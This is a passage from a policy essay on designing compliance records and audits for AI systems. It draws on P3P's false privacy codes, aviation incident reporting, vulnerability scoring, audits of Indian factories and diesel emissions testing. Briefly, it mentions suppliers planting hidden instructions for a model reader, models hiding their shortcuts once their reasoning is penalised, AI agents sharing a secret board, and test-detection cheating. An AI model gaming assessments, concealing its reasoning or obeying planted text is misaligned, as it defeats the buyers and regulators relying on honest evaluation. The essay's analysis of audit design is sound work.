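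The last row follows from two sensible rules. Sites declared only the practices they engaged in, so a missing token meant that the site did not engage in that practice. Browsers also had to ignore any token they didn't recognise. Dean Hachamovitch, who ran Internet Explorer, explained in a Microsoft blog post quoted by Out-Law that this second rule left room for later additions. Under the two rules together, a policy made entirely of nonsense amounted to a promise not to use the data for anything. Internet Explorer looked only for unacceptable combinations of tokens and never checked that the required ones were there, so, as Cranor put it in IAPP's *Experts say P3P lacks transparency* (2010), "if you don't say anything, then you don't say something unsatisfactory".

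In 2009 Facebook's entire compact policy was the word `HONK`. By August 2010 it was `DSP LAW`, two valid tokens about resolving disputes that gave no information about data. Amazon's was `AMZN`. Later Facebook replaced its tokens with an English sentence saying it had no P3P policy, and Google sent a similar one beginning "This is not a P3P policy!" Internet Explorer treated Google's sentence as a satisfactory answer, though a person would read it as a refusal to answer. Cubrilovic (2012), in *Facebook and many other sites also bypass Internet Explorer privacy controls*, estimated that almost 500 of the 10,000 most popular sites were sending invalid policies.

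### What 33,139 sites sent

In August 2010, Leon and colleagues visited 55,636 web addresses and found compact policies at 33,139. Most of the addresses came from the records of a search engine for P3P sites, so the sample wasn't random. They wrote software to look for invalid tokens, missing required tokens, and tokens that contradicted each other, such as a telemarketing token from a site that didn't collect phone numbers.

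Errors appeared in 11,176 of the compact policies, or 34 per cent. Six large domains accounted for 40 per cent of the faulty ones, and the error rate fell to 24 per cent when each domain was counted only once. Only 21 per cent of the sites had the required full policy. Internet Explorer's default setting would have accepted 99 per cent of the compact policies and 98 per cent of the faulty ones.

Many of the errors were clearly accidental. People swapped letters, writing `OPT` for `OTP`, or used a token from an early draft of the standard. The researchers left another 5,295 sites out of the total because their only error was a redundant `a` on one token, which they considered harmless. To judge the rest, Leon and colleagues checked whether each site had also published a full policy, which took more effort and did not help get cookies past the browser. They found one on 27 per cent of sites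 with no detectable errors and 31 per cent of sites with the telemarketing contradiction, whose owners had probably tried to comply but misunderstood the tokens. Only 7 per cent of sites with invented or missing tokens had one. The researchers concluded that most of the errors came from people who wanted their cookies accepted and gave no thought to accuracy.

Copied policies were the best evidence for this. The policy `CAO PSA OUR`, which lacks required tokens, appeared 2,756 times, and the researchers traced it to Microsoft's own support website. Internet Explorer sometimes mistook part of a company's own page for third-party content and blocked its cookies, and Microsoft recommended these tokens as a workaround. An administrator who followed this advice was probably trying to fix a broken page, not deceive anyone, but the tokens were still unrelated to what the site did. Microsoft removed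 the advice shortly after the study came out.

The policy in the table of tokens above appeared even more often, 4,360 times. It came from a 2002 blog post, which promised that the policy would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting". The sites using it are not among the 11,176 because it contains none of the errors the software could detect, so Leon and colleagues checked 30 of them by hand. Fifteen, including Harvard's economics department, had no privacy policy the researchers could find. Five had one that didn't mention cookies, and the other ten had policies that didn't match the tokens. If the remaining copies were as unreliable as these 30, nearly half of all the compact policies in the study were wrong.

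Certification made no visible difference to the error rate. TRUSTe awarded privacy seals to websites, and 391 of its certified sites had compact policies. Of those policies, 134 (34 per cent) contained errors, the same rate as in the whole sample. TRUSTe acknowledged that it didn't check P3P when it reviewed a site.

### Why so many codes were false

The simplest explanation is that Internet Explorer rewarded any acceptable string of tokens without checking whether it was complete or true, and companies had nothing to fear if it was false. Cranor and her co-authors favour this account. She helped design P3P, so she may be inclined to blame the browser and the regulators before the standard, and the other explanations are worth considering.

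One explanation for P3P's failure is that too few sites took part. *P3P Deployment on Websites* (Cranor, Egelman and colleagues, 2007) found full policies at only 10 per cent of the sites that came up in typical searches, and at 21 per cent for shopping searches. This helps explain why people never used P3P to choose between sites based on privacy, as its designers had hoped they would. It doesn't explain why participating sites sent false codes. Advertising networks depended on third-party cookies and widely adopted P3P because of Internet Explorer's rules, so the same incentive led them to take part and produced many of the false codes.

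TRUSTe's president partly blamed consumer indifference. Few Internet Explorer users had heard of P3P, so few would complain about a false code. But the browser made its decisions automatically so that users wouldn't have to think about them. And people did care when the information was easy to see. Cranor describes an experiment in which 89 people bought products online with their own credit cards. Without privacy ratings, most chose the cheapest shop. When ratings based on P3P appeared beside the search results, a significant number paid more to buy from a shop with a better policy.

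The companies blamed the standard. In *Google Responds To Microsoft Accusations About Bypassing IE Privacy Setting*, Whetstone, a Google executive, called it "impractical" to comply while offering modern web features. Facebook called P3P out of date, and Amazon complained of its "binary limitations". This defence has some force, because compact policies did misrepresent some honest companies. Errors were also common where sites had nothing to gain from them. An earlier study found faulty syntax in 73 per cent of 14,720 full policies, though most of those faults didn't stop software from reading the file. Complexity therefore explains many of the mistakes, but not `HONK` or the thousands of sites that took the same tokens from a blog.

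How much better checking would have helped depends on what the browser checked. Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation* (2013) describes an option in Internet Explorer 10 and 11, off by default, to reject any policy with an invalid token. On the 2010 figures, this would have stopped `AMZN` and about 3,800 other policies. It would have let through both of the widely copied policies, since all their tokens are valid, and might have rejected the 5,295 sites with the harmless extra letter. Under the unfinished version 1.1, browsers would have ignored any compact policy without a full policy behind it. That would have disqualified 79 per cent of the sites in the study, including all but 12 of those that had copied the blog, though sites could have started copying full policies too. Leon and colleagues expected that stricter browsers would reduce the errors they had measured but might increase the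 kinds that software can't detect.

### Enforcement and the end of P3P

Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, foresaw this problem in a 1999 book. He wrote that a company that broke a privacy promise made through its web server would be committing fraud, which was a matter for the law, not software. In 2002, regulators from several countries agreed that a P3P policy was legally binding. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, appeared to have the power to act against companies with false policies. But Cranor found that no regulator had publicly taken such action by June 2012, two years after the study named some of the best-known offenders.

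Private lawsuits achieved little more. In March 2011 a group of users sued Amazon, alleging that it had used a token it knew to be invalid, according to *Plaintiffs Squeak Past Motion to Dismiss in Amazon P3P Case* on Eric Goldman's blog. The court dismissed the case that December because the users had not alleged any harm. *The Cookie Crumbles for Amazon Privacy Plaintiffs* (2011), on the same blog, reports that the court also indicated that the disclosures in Amazon's written privacy policy would probably defeat a claim based on the misleading code. On that reasoning, a company can send a browser a false code as long as it discloses the truth in a privacy policy, which hardly anyone reads. The users tried again, but the judge dismissed their computer-fraud claim for good, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Court Dismisses CFAA Claim Against Amazon for Secret Cookie Installation* (2012).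 One other claim survived until November 2012, when the two sides settled on undisclosed terms, according to Inside Privacy's *Amazon Settles Flash Cookie Lawsuit*.

By then P3P had few defenders. Internet Explorer still blocked cookies that came without a P3P code, so many companies kept sending codes that they openly described as meaningless. By 2013 no other mainstream browser supported the standard. W3C retired version 1.1 in August 2018.

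### How far the comparison with AI goes

Cranor's main lesson is that a scheme needs both an incentive to take part and a penalty for lying. The more a good code is worth, the more a company gains by faking it. A purchasing program that blocks AI products without a code and admits any product marked `satisfied` would give suppliers the same options Internet Explorer gave advertisers.

P3P also weakens the argument that a code loses little information if it links to the evidence. Every compact policy was supposed to summarize a full policy, but the browser never opened the full policy when making a decision, and most sites didn't write one. AI headers that link to a full report could have the same problem if gateways act on the grade and never follow the link.

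The comparison with AI systems is weaker for the evidence behind a declaration. A full P3P policy was only a longer declaration by the same company, and outsiders couldn't see what Facebook did with data on its own servers, whereas an auditor with access to an AI system can rerun its tests. Digital signatures, which P3P's compact policies lacked, would make less difference, since nobody doubted that `HONK` came from Facebook. A signature is more useful if it comes from an auditor who ran the tests, though TRUSTe's seals show why readers should still ask what the auditor examined.

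A vocabulary for AI will probably be harder to settle than P3P's was, because AI systems can act in ways that nobody has thought to categorize. For example, nobody had a category for 1,200 AI agents sharing a secret message board before it happened. P3P's designers could list most of what a website might do with personal data, and their list lasted for a decade.

The other big difference is that the EU's AI Act is binding, while P3P was voluntary for nearly all companies and had no general US privacy law behind it. Under the Act, authorities can fine a provider for dodging the rules without waiting for a user to prove harm in court, the obstacle that defeated most of the case against Amazon. Other companies were protected because regulators didn't use their power to act, and that could happen again under the AI Act.

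## Designing the record: reasons, limits and unknown values

Enforcement might have stopped Facebook from sending `HONK`, but it would not have helped the council that bought its neighbour's chatbot. The code `satisfied` was honest and correct, yet the council still lacked the reasons behind it, its limits and any indication of what nobody had tested. Older schemes in aviation, software security and the web have tried to restore some of this information to the record, and a few have run long enough for their drawbacks to be clear.

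### Keeping the story and protecting the person who tells it

In October 1974, a United Airlines flight had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but United shared the warning only within the company. In 1976 the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), where pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report anything they think was unsafe. NASA runs it with money from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that can punish those same people. The FAA's *NASA Reporting* explains that an independent administrator isn't tempted to filter reports to anyone's advantage, as an airline running its own system might be.

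Reporters to the ASRS describe what happened in their own words. Two experienced analysts screen each report within five working days and can send an alert if they see a hazard. They choose some reports for detailed analysis, telephone the reporter if anything is unclear, and only then add codes. For example, one set of boxes on the coding form covers whether a component had a design problem, failed, malfunctioned or was "improperly operated". The public database keeps the narrative beside the codes, so a researcher can find similar cases by code and then read what happened in each.

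Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA won't fine a pilot or suspend her licence for a violation if she reports it to NASA within 10 days. This applies only if the violation was inadvertent, was her first in five years, and didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. NASA removes the names and destroys the original report.

By the end of 2023, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) had received about 2.07 million reports and issued 7,436 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. One alert in 2023 concerned markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that the area met standards but the markings could be hard to identify in bad weather. It said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. A compliance code for that pavement would have been `satisfied` before and after the change. Other countries and industries have copied the system, which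 suggests people find it useful, though nobody can say how many accidents it has prevented.

The reports can't show how often anything happens. The FAA warns that nobody verifies most of them and that many events go unreported. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2009), a study by the US Congress's audit office, describes a spike in reports of wrong-runway use after a fatal wrong-runway accident in Kentucky in 2006. Presumably pilots had started reporting a larger share of these mistakes rather than making more of them. If 1,000 events occur one year and people report 5 per cent of them, the system receives 50 reports. If 800 occur the next year and people report 10 per cent, it receives 80, so reports rise by 60 per cent while events fall by 20 per cent.

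NASA tried to supply the missing rates by telephoning a sample of pilots, aiming for 8,000 to 9,000 interviews a year. It stopped collecting data in 2004, and nobody fully analysed the answers. The National Academies found that many of the numbers pilots gave were implausibly large and that the sample included too many pilots of wide-body aircraft.

An AI scheme could collect both kinds of evidence more cheaply. Testers who feel that a model is slightly off, or caseworkers who see a chatbot discourage a claimant, could send their accounts to a body with no power to punish them. Rates would come from a random sample of the benefits office's 40,000 monthly conversations, which it already logs. The immunity should cover the person, not the company, or a developer could escape penalties by reporting itself. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, because few companies train the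 largest models and a detailed story could identify the employee who told it. ASRS left the make and model of aircraft out of its database until 1995, and an AI version might have to leave out similar details.

### One insulin pump, four answers

A narrative helps people understand a problem, but somebody still has to decide what to do about it. Software security has two well-known ways of categorising flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) instead helps a particular organisation decide whether to defer the repair, schedule it, do it "out-of-cycle" (sooner than usual, with overtime if necessary) or do it immediately.

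One flaw affected certain Medtronic insulin pumps. If the owner had switched on two optional features, an attacker could record the signal from the pump's remote control and replay it to deliver a dose of insulin.

Scoring the insulin pump flaw in CVSS version 3 takes eight answers. In one set that fits the description, the attacker must be nearby and faces difficult conditions, but needs no account and no help from the victim. The effect stays within the pump, where it seriously corrupts the device's behaviour ("integrity") without exposing data or shutting the pump down. The first four answers give 8.22 × 0.62 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 1.62, and the damage gives 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The total of 5.22 rounds up to 5.3, or "medium", which is the flaw's published score. None of the eight answers concerns whether somebody could die, so serious integrity damage counts as 0.56 whether the attacker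 changes an insulin dose or a shop's price list.

SSVC's developers at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), an American security group, rated the same flaw in a trial of their first version. According to CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*, the most common answers included a "hazardous" effect on safety, which led to a decision to repair the flaw out-of-cycle. A flaw in a company's treasury software, with a CVSS score of 8.8, could wait for scheduled maintenance. SSVC and CVSS therefore ranked the two flaws in opposite orders.

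SSVC's own answer has since changed. If analysts carried their answers over to the example table in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*, an organisation using the pump would get `scheduled`, even with human impact rated highest. A fourth answer comes from a directive that CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued to federal agencies in June. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out the directive's four questions.

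| Scheme | Main facts used | Result for the pump |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 3.0 | Difficulty of attack; technical damage | 5.3, medium |
| SSVC version 1 | Known attack method; hazard to safety; loss of an essential function | Repair out-of-cycle |
| SSVC, current example table | Known attack method; limited exposure; attack hard to automate; human impact | Repair at scheduled maintenance |
| CISA directive | Not on the list of exploited flaws (assumed here); not on a public network; hard to automate; partial control | Repair at the next major upgrade |

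CISA's table is meant for agencies with far more flaws than they can repair at once. It has no question about physical harm, so it would be a poor fit for a hospital assessing insulin pumps. For the agencies, the advantage of building the table around a decision is that the same flaw can have different deadlines on different machines, a distinction that a single severity score can't make. A flaw that gives an attacker total control and is easy to automate, but isn't on the list of exploited flaws, has a 60-day deadline on an internal machine and a three-day deadline on one exposed to the internet.

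Both schemes have done poorly in tests of consistency. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) had 196 CVSS users rate common flaws. The users split about 60 to 40 on whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, for every flaw chosen to test that question. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68 per cent of those changed at least one severity rating. Each person had rated four flaws, so this is roughly the result expected if every rating had a one-in-four chance of changing. One participant admitted picking an answer arbitrarily to force a low score. Years of experience made no difference to accuracy, but knowing the official guidance did, and 30 per cent had never consulted it.

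The SSVC trial was much smaller. Six analysts, five of whom had helped write the scheme, rated nine flaws. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.81 on whether attackers were already exploiting a flaw, but only 0.30 on the action a user of the software should take. They agreed least, at 0.12, on a flaw's effect on safety, a human consequence that CVSS leaves out. CERT/CC then rewrote the questions but did not repeat the test, so there is no good evidence that people apply SSVC more consistently than CVSS.

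Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, applied CVSS and SSVC to 600 Microsoft flaws and found that the two agreed no more often than chance. Schemes designed for different questions needn't agree, but a company that uses both will get conflicting instructions. When the researchers assumed a medium impact on the organisation, SSVC produced a shorter list, with 8, 13 and 37 flaws in its top three groups, while the top three CVSS bands held more than half of the flaws. When they assumed a low or high impact, SSVC's top three groups also held more than half.

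For AI, this suggests that suppliers should publish measured facts and that each buyer should apply its own decision table. The city could then use System B for the main language only, while a council with many second-language claimants could reject it. CERT/CC accepts that two teams may reach different priorities from the same facts if each documents its rule and applies it consistently. However, every buyer would have to judge how serious a wrong answer would be, which the SSVC analysts found hardest. A regulator could help by publishing a default table with worked examples.

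### Who refused, and under what rule

Buyers and users also need to know who made a decision. Since 2016, web servers have had a status code, 451, for refusing a request because of a legal demand. The standard recommends that the error page name the party that made the demand, the law behind it, and the people and material it covers. A separate link can identify the party doing the blocking, which may be an internet provider acting on a court's order. Readers can then tell a legal block from a fault and know whom to challenge.

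The standard only recommends including an explanation, so a 451 without one is still valid. After the EU's data-protection law took effect in 2018, some American local newspapers used the code to turn away European readers. Their notices named the law and the region but no authority, because the publishers had chosen to block these readers without any authority demanding it. The code made their choice look like an order, though this one group of sites doesn't show how common that is across the web. The standard also warns that some authorities may forbid any mention of their demands, so content can be blocked without a 451 appearing.

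Evidence from outside the web also supports giving reasons. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, cites research showing that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when an authority explains them in terms they understand. For decisions with serious consequences, Abiri suggests short letters in plain language and a way to have the decision reviewed.

Vidiniotis's gateway would also send HTTP status 451 for a banned AI system. The response should include the rule, who applied it and where to appeal, so that users can distinguish a regulator's ban from a supplier's policy or an automated inference by the gateway. Giving full reasons would sometimes help people get around a filter, but naming the rule without describing how the filter detects violations would avoid most of that risk.

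### Rewriting `satisfied`

The benefits chatbot's code could carry its limits with it. This version uses the results from the original example and adds invented dates.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Overall result | 460 of 500 answers correct; 90% required; `satisfied` |
| Self-employed claimants | 26 of 50 correct; 90% required; `not-satisfied` |
| Second language | `unknown`: nobody has tested it |
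| Rule and assessor | City accuracy rule, version 2; the assessor's name |
| Version | Model, instructions and tools in use on 2 March 2026 |
| Setting | Written questions about housing support; no access to personal files |
| Evidence | Link to the questions, replies and assessor's comments |
| Date of test | 9 March 2026 |
| Expiry | 9 September 2026, or any change to the version or setting |

The value `unknown` is useful only if the purchasing program does something different when it finds it. SSVC handles unknowns badly. Its value `none` for exploitation means no evidence of attacks and no published attack method, so it covers both a flaw that experts have watched for months and one that nobody has looked at. In both cases, the repair becomes less urgent. That may be tolerable for software flaws, because security firms are always looking for attacks, but nobody routinely checks the chatbot's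 second language.

How the council treats `unknown` affects whether suppliers run the test at all. Suppose full approval is worth 100 to a supplier, approval for the main language alone is worth 40, and a second-language test costs 10. If the council treats `unknown` as a pass, the supplier has no reason to test. If the council gives main-language approval for `unknown` but rejects a system that fails the test, testing pays only when the chance of passing is above one in two (100*p* − 10 > 40). If the council also gives main-language approval after a failed test, testing pays whenever the chance of passing is above one in six (100*p* + 40(1 − *p*) − 10 > 40).

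In this case, the supplier should be penalized no more for a disclosed failure than for an undisclosed one. The program would approve the chatbot for the main language and send claimants who use other languages to staff. Rejecting every product with an `unknown` would encourage even more testing, but it would deny main-language claimants a tool that works for them and tempt assessors to guess.

A record's expiry should depend on changes to the system as well as a date. A program can easily check New York's yearly bias audits, but they are too infrequent for products whose models change every few months. CERT/CC's guidance on patches handles one case better, by counting a firewall setting that reduces a flaw's urgency only until someone changes the setting. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes something similar for government AI, with a dossier recording each system's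 purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, and a rule specifying which model updates require a new legal process. Retesting costs money, so suppliers will want to call every update minor. Listing the changes that count, such as a new model or a new tool, would leave them less room to argue.

An expired result should become `unknown`, not `not-satisfied`, because nobody has found a failure. The old result should stay in the record with its date, since an inquiry may need to establish what the council could have known when it bought the product.

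### Changing the categories without losing the past

The pump's move from `out-of-cycle` to `scheduled` could look like a fall in risk to anyone comparing records from different years. CERT/CC now gives every question, list of answers and decision table its own version number, so a program can detect that two results came from different tables. An AI scheme should do the same, and should never give an old code a new meaning.

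Version numbers mark a break in the series but don't make the old and new codes comparable. If the record keeps the underlying answers as well as the final code, an analyst can run old cases through the new table, as long as the questions haven't changed. After its trial, CERT/CC dropped a question about a supplier's range of products because analysts disagreed about it, and replaced it with one about how useful the flaw is to an attacker. Answers to the old question can't be converted into answers to the new one.

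The remedy is to code some cases under both the old and new categories. When the United States adopted a new classification of causes of death in 1999, government statisticians applied the old and new versions to the same deaths from 1996. They attributed about 30 per cent fewer deaths to influenza and pneumonia under the new version. Anyone who ignored the change would have mistaken this drop for a real fall in deaths from those diseases. An AI regulator that revised its incident codes could recode a few hundred old incidents and publish the differences. This takes staff time and is possible only if someone has kept the incident narratives.

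### If a language model can read the whole file

These additions make the record longer, but language models can read long records quickly. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) argue that large institutions have relied on standardised, context-free "thin" descriptions because only people could write and interpret "thick" ones. They think language models can now do part of that work at scale. Caputo makes a similar case for courts and legislatures, which could use the models to query huge files at much lower cost. A recent revision of one American air-quality limit, for example, drew 700,000 comments.

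The argument is strong in the chatbot's case. A model could read all 40,000 conversations, pick out those with self-employed claimants and estimate how the system would perform with another council's population. The buyer could ask its own question instead of accepting the answer to the city's question.

Repeatability is one reason to keep fixed codes anyway. Kim and colleagues' rating scheme involves about 80 judgements, any of which can limit the overall grade. If a model reader repeated each judgement 99 per cent of the time on a second reading, and its changes were independent, it would reproduce all 80 only 45 per cent of the time. The CVSS study found that human assessors are hardly more consistent, and a frozen model with published instructions might well be more consistent than they are. But the record would then also have to include the model's version, and replacing the model would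 create another break in the series.

Manipulation is a more serious problem, because suppliers write much of the evidence. A supplier could hide an instruction to the model in a long document, or try hundreds of wordings on the same model and submit the one it rated best. A trick that worked once would work on every buyer using that model. Even without tricks, rewarding reassuring narratives could make them less informative, much as penalising a model's written reasoning taught it to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Kommers and colleagues warn that their own approach could fail by imposing a standard that is harder to notice than the old one.

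Legal certainty is also a problem, as it was for learned risk scores, because suppliers need a rule they can read before launch and dispute afterwards. Abiri counts publication, stability and consistent application among the visible signs that power is not arbitrary. A model's overall assessment of a file would provide none of these, even if it were usually right.

Kommers and colleagues' most concrete proposal in fact produces codes. A model would write a scoring guide for the material at hand and use it to give each text a number, with people checking a sample. A new guide for each product would suit that product well but make products very hard to compare. As with learned categories, it would be safer to let the model search and use a published rule to decide the category. If the model flagged two dozen of the chatbot's replies as wrong, a caseworker could check them in an hour or two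 before anyone changed the code.

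## Designing the checks: independent assessors, surprise tests and penalties

A caseworker who checks flagged replies needs them to be what the chatbot actually said. Even a well-designed record can't guarantee this if the supplier chooses the assessor, knows the questions in advance and loses nothing by being wrong. Regulators of factories, hospitals and cars have tried to change these conditions, and the best evidence comes from a randomised experiment in India.

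### Who hires the auditor

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required yearly pollution audits from many of its dirtier factories. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the readings to the regulator. An audit team could take at most 15 plants, a firm could keep a client for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

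In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to new rules for two years.

| | Ordinary plants | Plants under the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
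| Payment | The plant paid, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors knew of | Engineering colleges remeasured a random fifth of readings, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy (second year only) | None | Pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges' |

Late in the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of the ordinary plants, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both sets of rules.

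At the ordinary plants, auditors reported that 93 per cent of readings for airborne particles were within the legal limit, while the colleges found that only 41 per cent were. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, with 73 per cent falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56 per cent of readings within the limits, and the auditors reported 29 percentage points more. The reform reduced this gap by about 23 points, cutting false reports of compliance by roughly 80 per cent.

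Pollution fell as well. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants than at the ordinary ones. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty ordinary plants raise the estimate, which drops to 0.11 if the most extreme 1 per cent of readings are capped.

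The share of plants' readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which seldom threatened closure or cut off the electricity of a plant slightly over the limit, but did so in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit. So honest reports changed behaviour where plants had reason to expect severe penalties. A truthful `not-satisfied` would probably change very little if no buyer or regulator acted on it.

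Every reformed plant got the whole package, so the experiment can't reliably separate the effects of its parts. There is weaker evidence about two parts. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at ordinary plants after a college had rechecked one of their readings there, which is tentative evidence that the repeat measurements helped. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of random assignment or central payment. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the reform didn't work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

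Each part probably depends on the others. An auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody checked them. Repeat measurements would be less effective if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would keep attracting clients. An assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements has to skip some of them.

Rechecking a fifth of the readings will catch most auditors who habitually lie. If each of an auditor's 15 plants independently has a one-in-five chance of a recheck, an auditor who invents the figures for all of them has only a 3.5 per cent chance of escaping detection (0.8¹⁵), compared with 80 per cent for one who lies about a single plant. The penalty for a single lie therefore has to be larger.

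Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced a benefit of about $7,300. They warn that the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors if the scheme ran longer. The reform did nothing about plants that sent no audit, about 30 per cent of them each year.

An AI scheme could copy most of this. Suppliers would pay a levy into a common fund, the regulator would choose an assessor at random, and a second assessor would repeat 100 of the chatbot's 500 test questions without notice. Random assignment would cost more for a complicated agent than for a factory, because each new assessor has to learn how the system works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for cases like this.

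### Laboratory tests and road tests

Gujarat's auditors still arranged their visits in advance under the reform, so a plant could run its pollution controls harder on the day. Carmakers had a greater advantage, because they knew the entire test. Until 2017, a new car in Europe qualified for sale by following a fixed sequence of speeds in a laboratory. Some makers installed software to cheat (Clean Energy Wire, 2024). Volkswagen's software looked for signs of a test, such as a steering wheel that didn't turn, and ran the full pollution controls only when it found them. The cheating became public in 2015.

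Cars could also do well on the test and badly elsewhere without any such software, since engineers could tune an engine to the known speeds. *Experimental Assessment of NOx Emissions from 73 Euro 6 Diesel Passenger Cars* covers models from 2012 to 2015, most of which met the limit for nitrogen oxides, 0.08 grams per kilometre, on the official cycle. On a different laboratory cycle, average emissions rose to between 0.13 and 0.21 grams, depending on the type of pollution control, and five cars emitted 7 to 15 times the limit. Such results show that the official score doesn't carry over to other conditions, but not whether anyone intended that. The ICCT, a research group on clean transport, later found levels above its own threshold for "suspicious" in at least 77 per cent of the tests and vehicle averages it reviewed, and took them as a sign of likely illegal software.

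In September 2017 the EU added a test on public roads that uses portable equipment to measure a car's exhaust. Before that, Euro 5 diesel cars emitted from just over 1 to 11 times their laboratory limit on the road, according to the ICCT. The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), a brief by the European Commission's scientists, reports road tests of 117 cars. Diesels approved under the old rules emitted up to several grams per kilometre, against limits of 0.18 or 0.08. All of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met the road limit.

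That limit was looser than the laboratory one. The EU allowed for the uncertainty of portable equipment by letting cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit at first, then 1.43 times, and 1.1 times since September 2023. For a diesel, that means 168, then 114, then 88 milligrams per kilometre. The realistic test was therefore less precise, and it took a few years for better equipment to remove most of the difference. The road test also covers only certain temperatures, altitudes and driving styles. The campaign group Transport & Environment (2018) argued that many of the new models were still not clean when customers drove them.

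Roadside instruments provide better evidence because they measure passing cars without prompting the car or driver to behave differently. TU Dresden (2025), using roadside measurements from across Europe between 2013 and 2023, concludes that road testing finally brought diesel nitrogen oxide emissions into line.

For carbon dioxide, by comparison, the EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test in 2017 but no road limit. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) compared official figures with drivers' reported fuel use. Real emissions exceeded the official ones by about 37 per cent for cars registered in 2016, and by 11 to 12 per cent for those registered between 2021 and 2023. Fuel meters inside about 8 million cars show a bigger gap, which grew from 18 per cent in 2021 to 19 per cent in 2023. So the better laboratory test helped a great deal, but the gap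 has started to widen again. The missing road limit may not be the whole reason, because the two pollutants also differ in other ways.

Plug-in hybrids did far worse, emitting about five times their official figure in 2023. The main cause was an assumption in the test that owners would drive on electricity much more than they do. This gap would arise even if no car could detect that it was being tested. A system that drafts benefit decisions could go wrong in the same way if it were approved on the assumption that caseworkers would read every draft carefully.

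EU law asks the Commission to work out how to use the meters' data to counter a growing gap, by lowering a maker's future targets to make up for the excess. An AI regulator could do something similar with logs. If a chatbot got 8 per cent of answers wrong in its test and 12 per cent wrong in a random sample of real conversations, the supplier would have to score four percentage points higher on the next test, so it would gain nothing from a test that understated the error rate.

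### How much suppliers should know in advance

Bevan and Hood (2004), in *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, wanted English hospitals to be less certain how they would be assessed, because the hospitals' star ratings had led to both faster treatment and altered records. They took as their model the unseen exam, where students who don't know the questions are safest studying the whole syllabus. Hospital managers had been in much the same position in the first two years of the ratings, when they knew the government's priorities but not exactly how it would calculate the stars. A regulator could also keep uncertain how much each measure counts. In an old and probably invented story, a Soviet factory with a target in tonnes made only enormous nails. If its manager hadn't known whether inspectors would weigh the nails or count them, it would have been better to make useful ones.

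In their later paper, Bevan and Hood proposed a remedy for what they called the "audit hole". The health service had many kinds of inspectors, but nobody systematically checked the data behind the ratings. Ministers had little reason to ask for such checks, which could have undermined the successes they were announcing. Bevan and Hood favoured a body responsible for auditing performance data, along with random in-person visits. Such visits can produce tips that a program reading compliance files would never get. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors rarely leave without a useful tip from a member of staff.

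They also saw the drawbacks of surprise. An organisation that knows an inspection is coming may examine itself closely, and random timing loses that benefit. If too much is unpredictable, managers treat the result as luck and stop planning. Suppliers could also object on grounds of fairness, since it is hard to defend penalising a company under a rule it couldn't read beforehand.

Bevan and Hood answer that a scheme can disclose its process in advance and everything else afterwards, as a lottery does with its rules and winning numbers. For the chatbot, the city could publish the topics, the 90 per cent threshold and the method of selection, then draw the questions secretly from recent conversations and release them after the test. The supplier would know the requirements but not the questions, so it could prepare only by making the chatbot good at all the topics.

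Somebody has to write 500 new reference answers for every surprise test, because released questions are no longer a surprise. A chatbot that is right 91 per cent of the time would also fail a 500-question draw by chance about one time in five, so a supplier that narrowly fails should be able to ask for a larger sample.

### Giving a manipulable score less weight

Suppliers will prepare for whatever they can, so a buyer can give less weight to the results that are easiest to influence. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) proves that this can make the buyer's ratings more accurate, even though the buyer is deliberately underusing real information.

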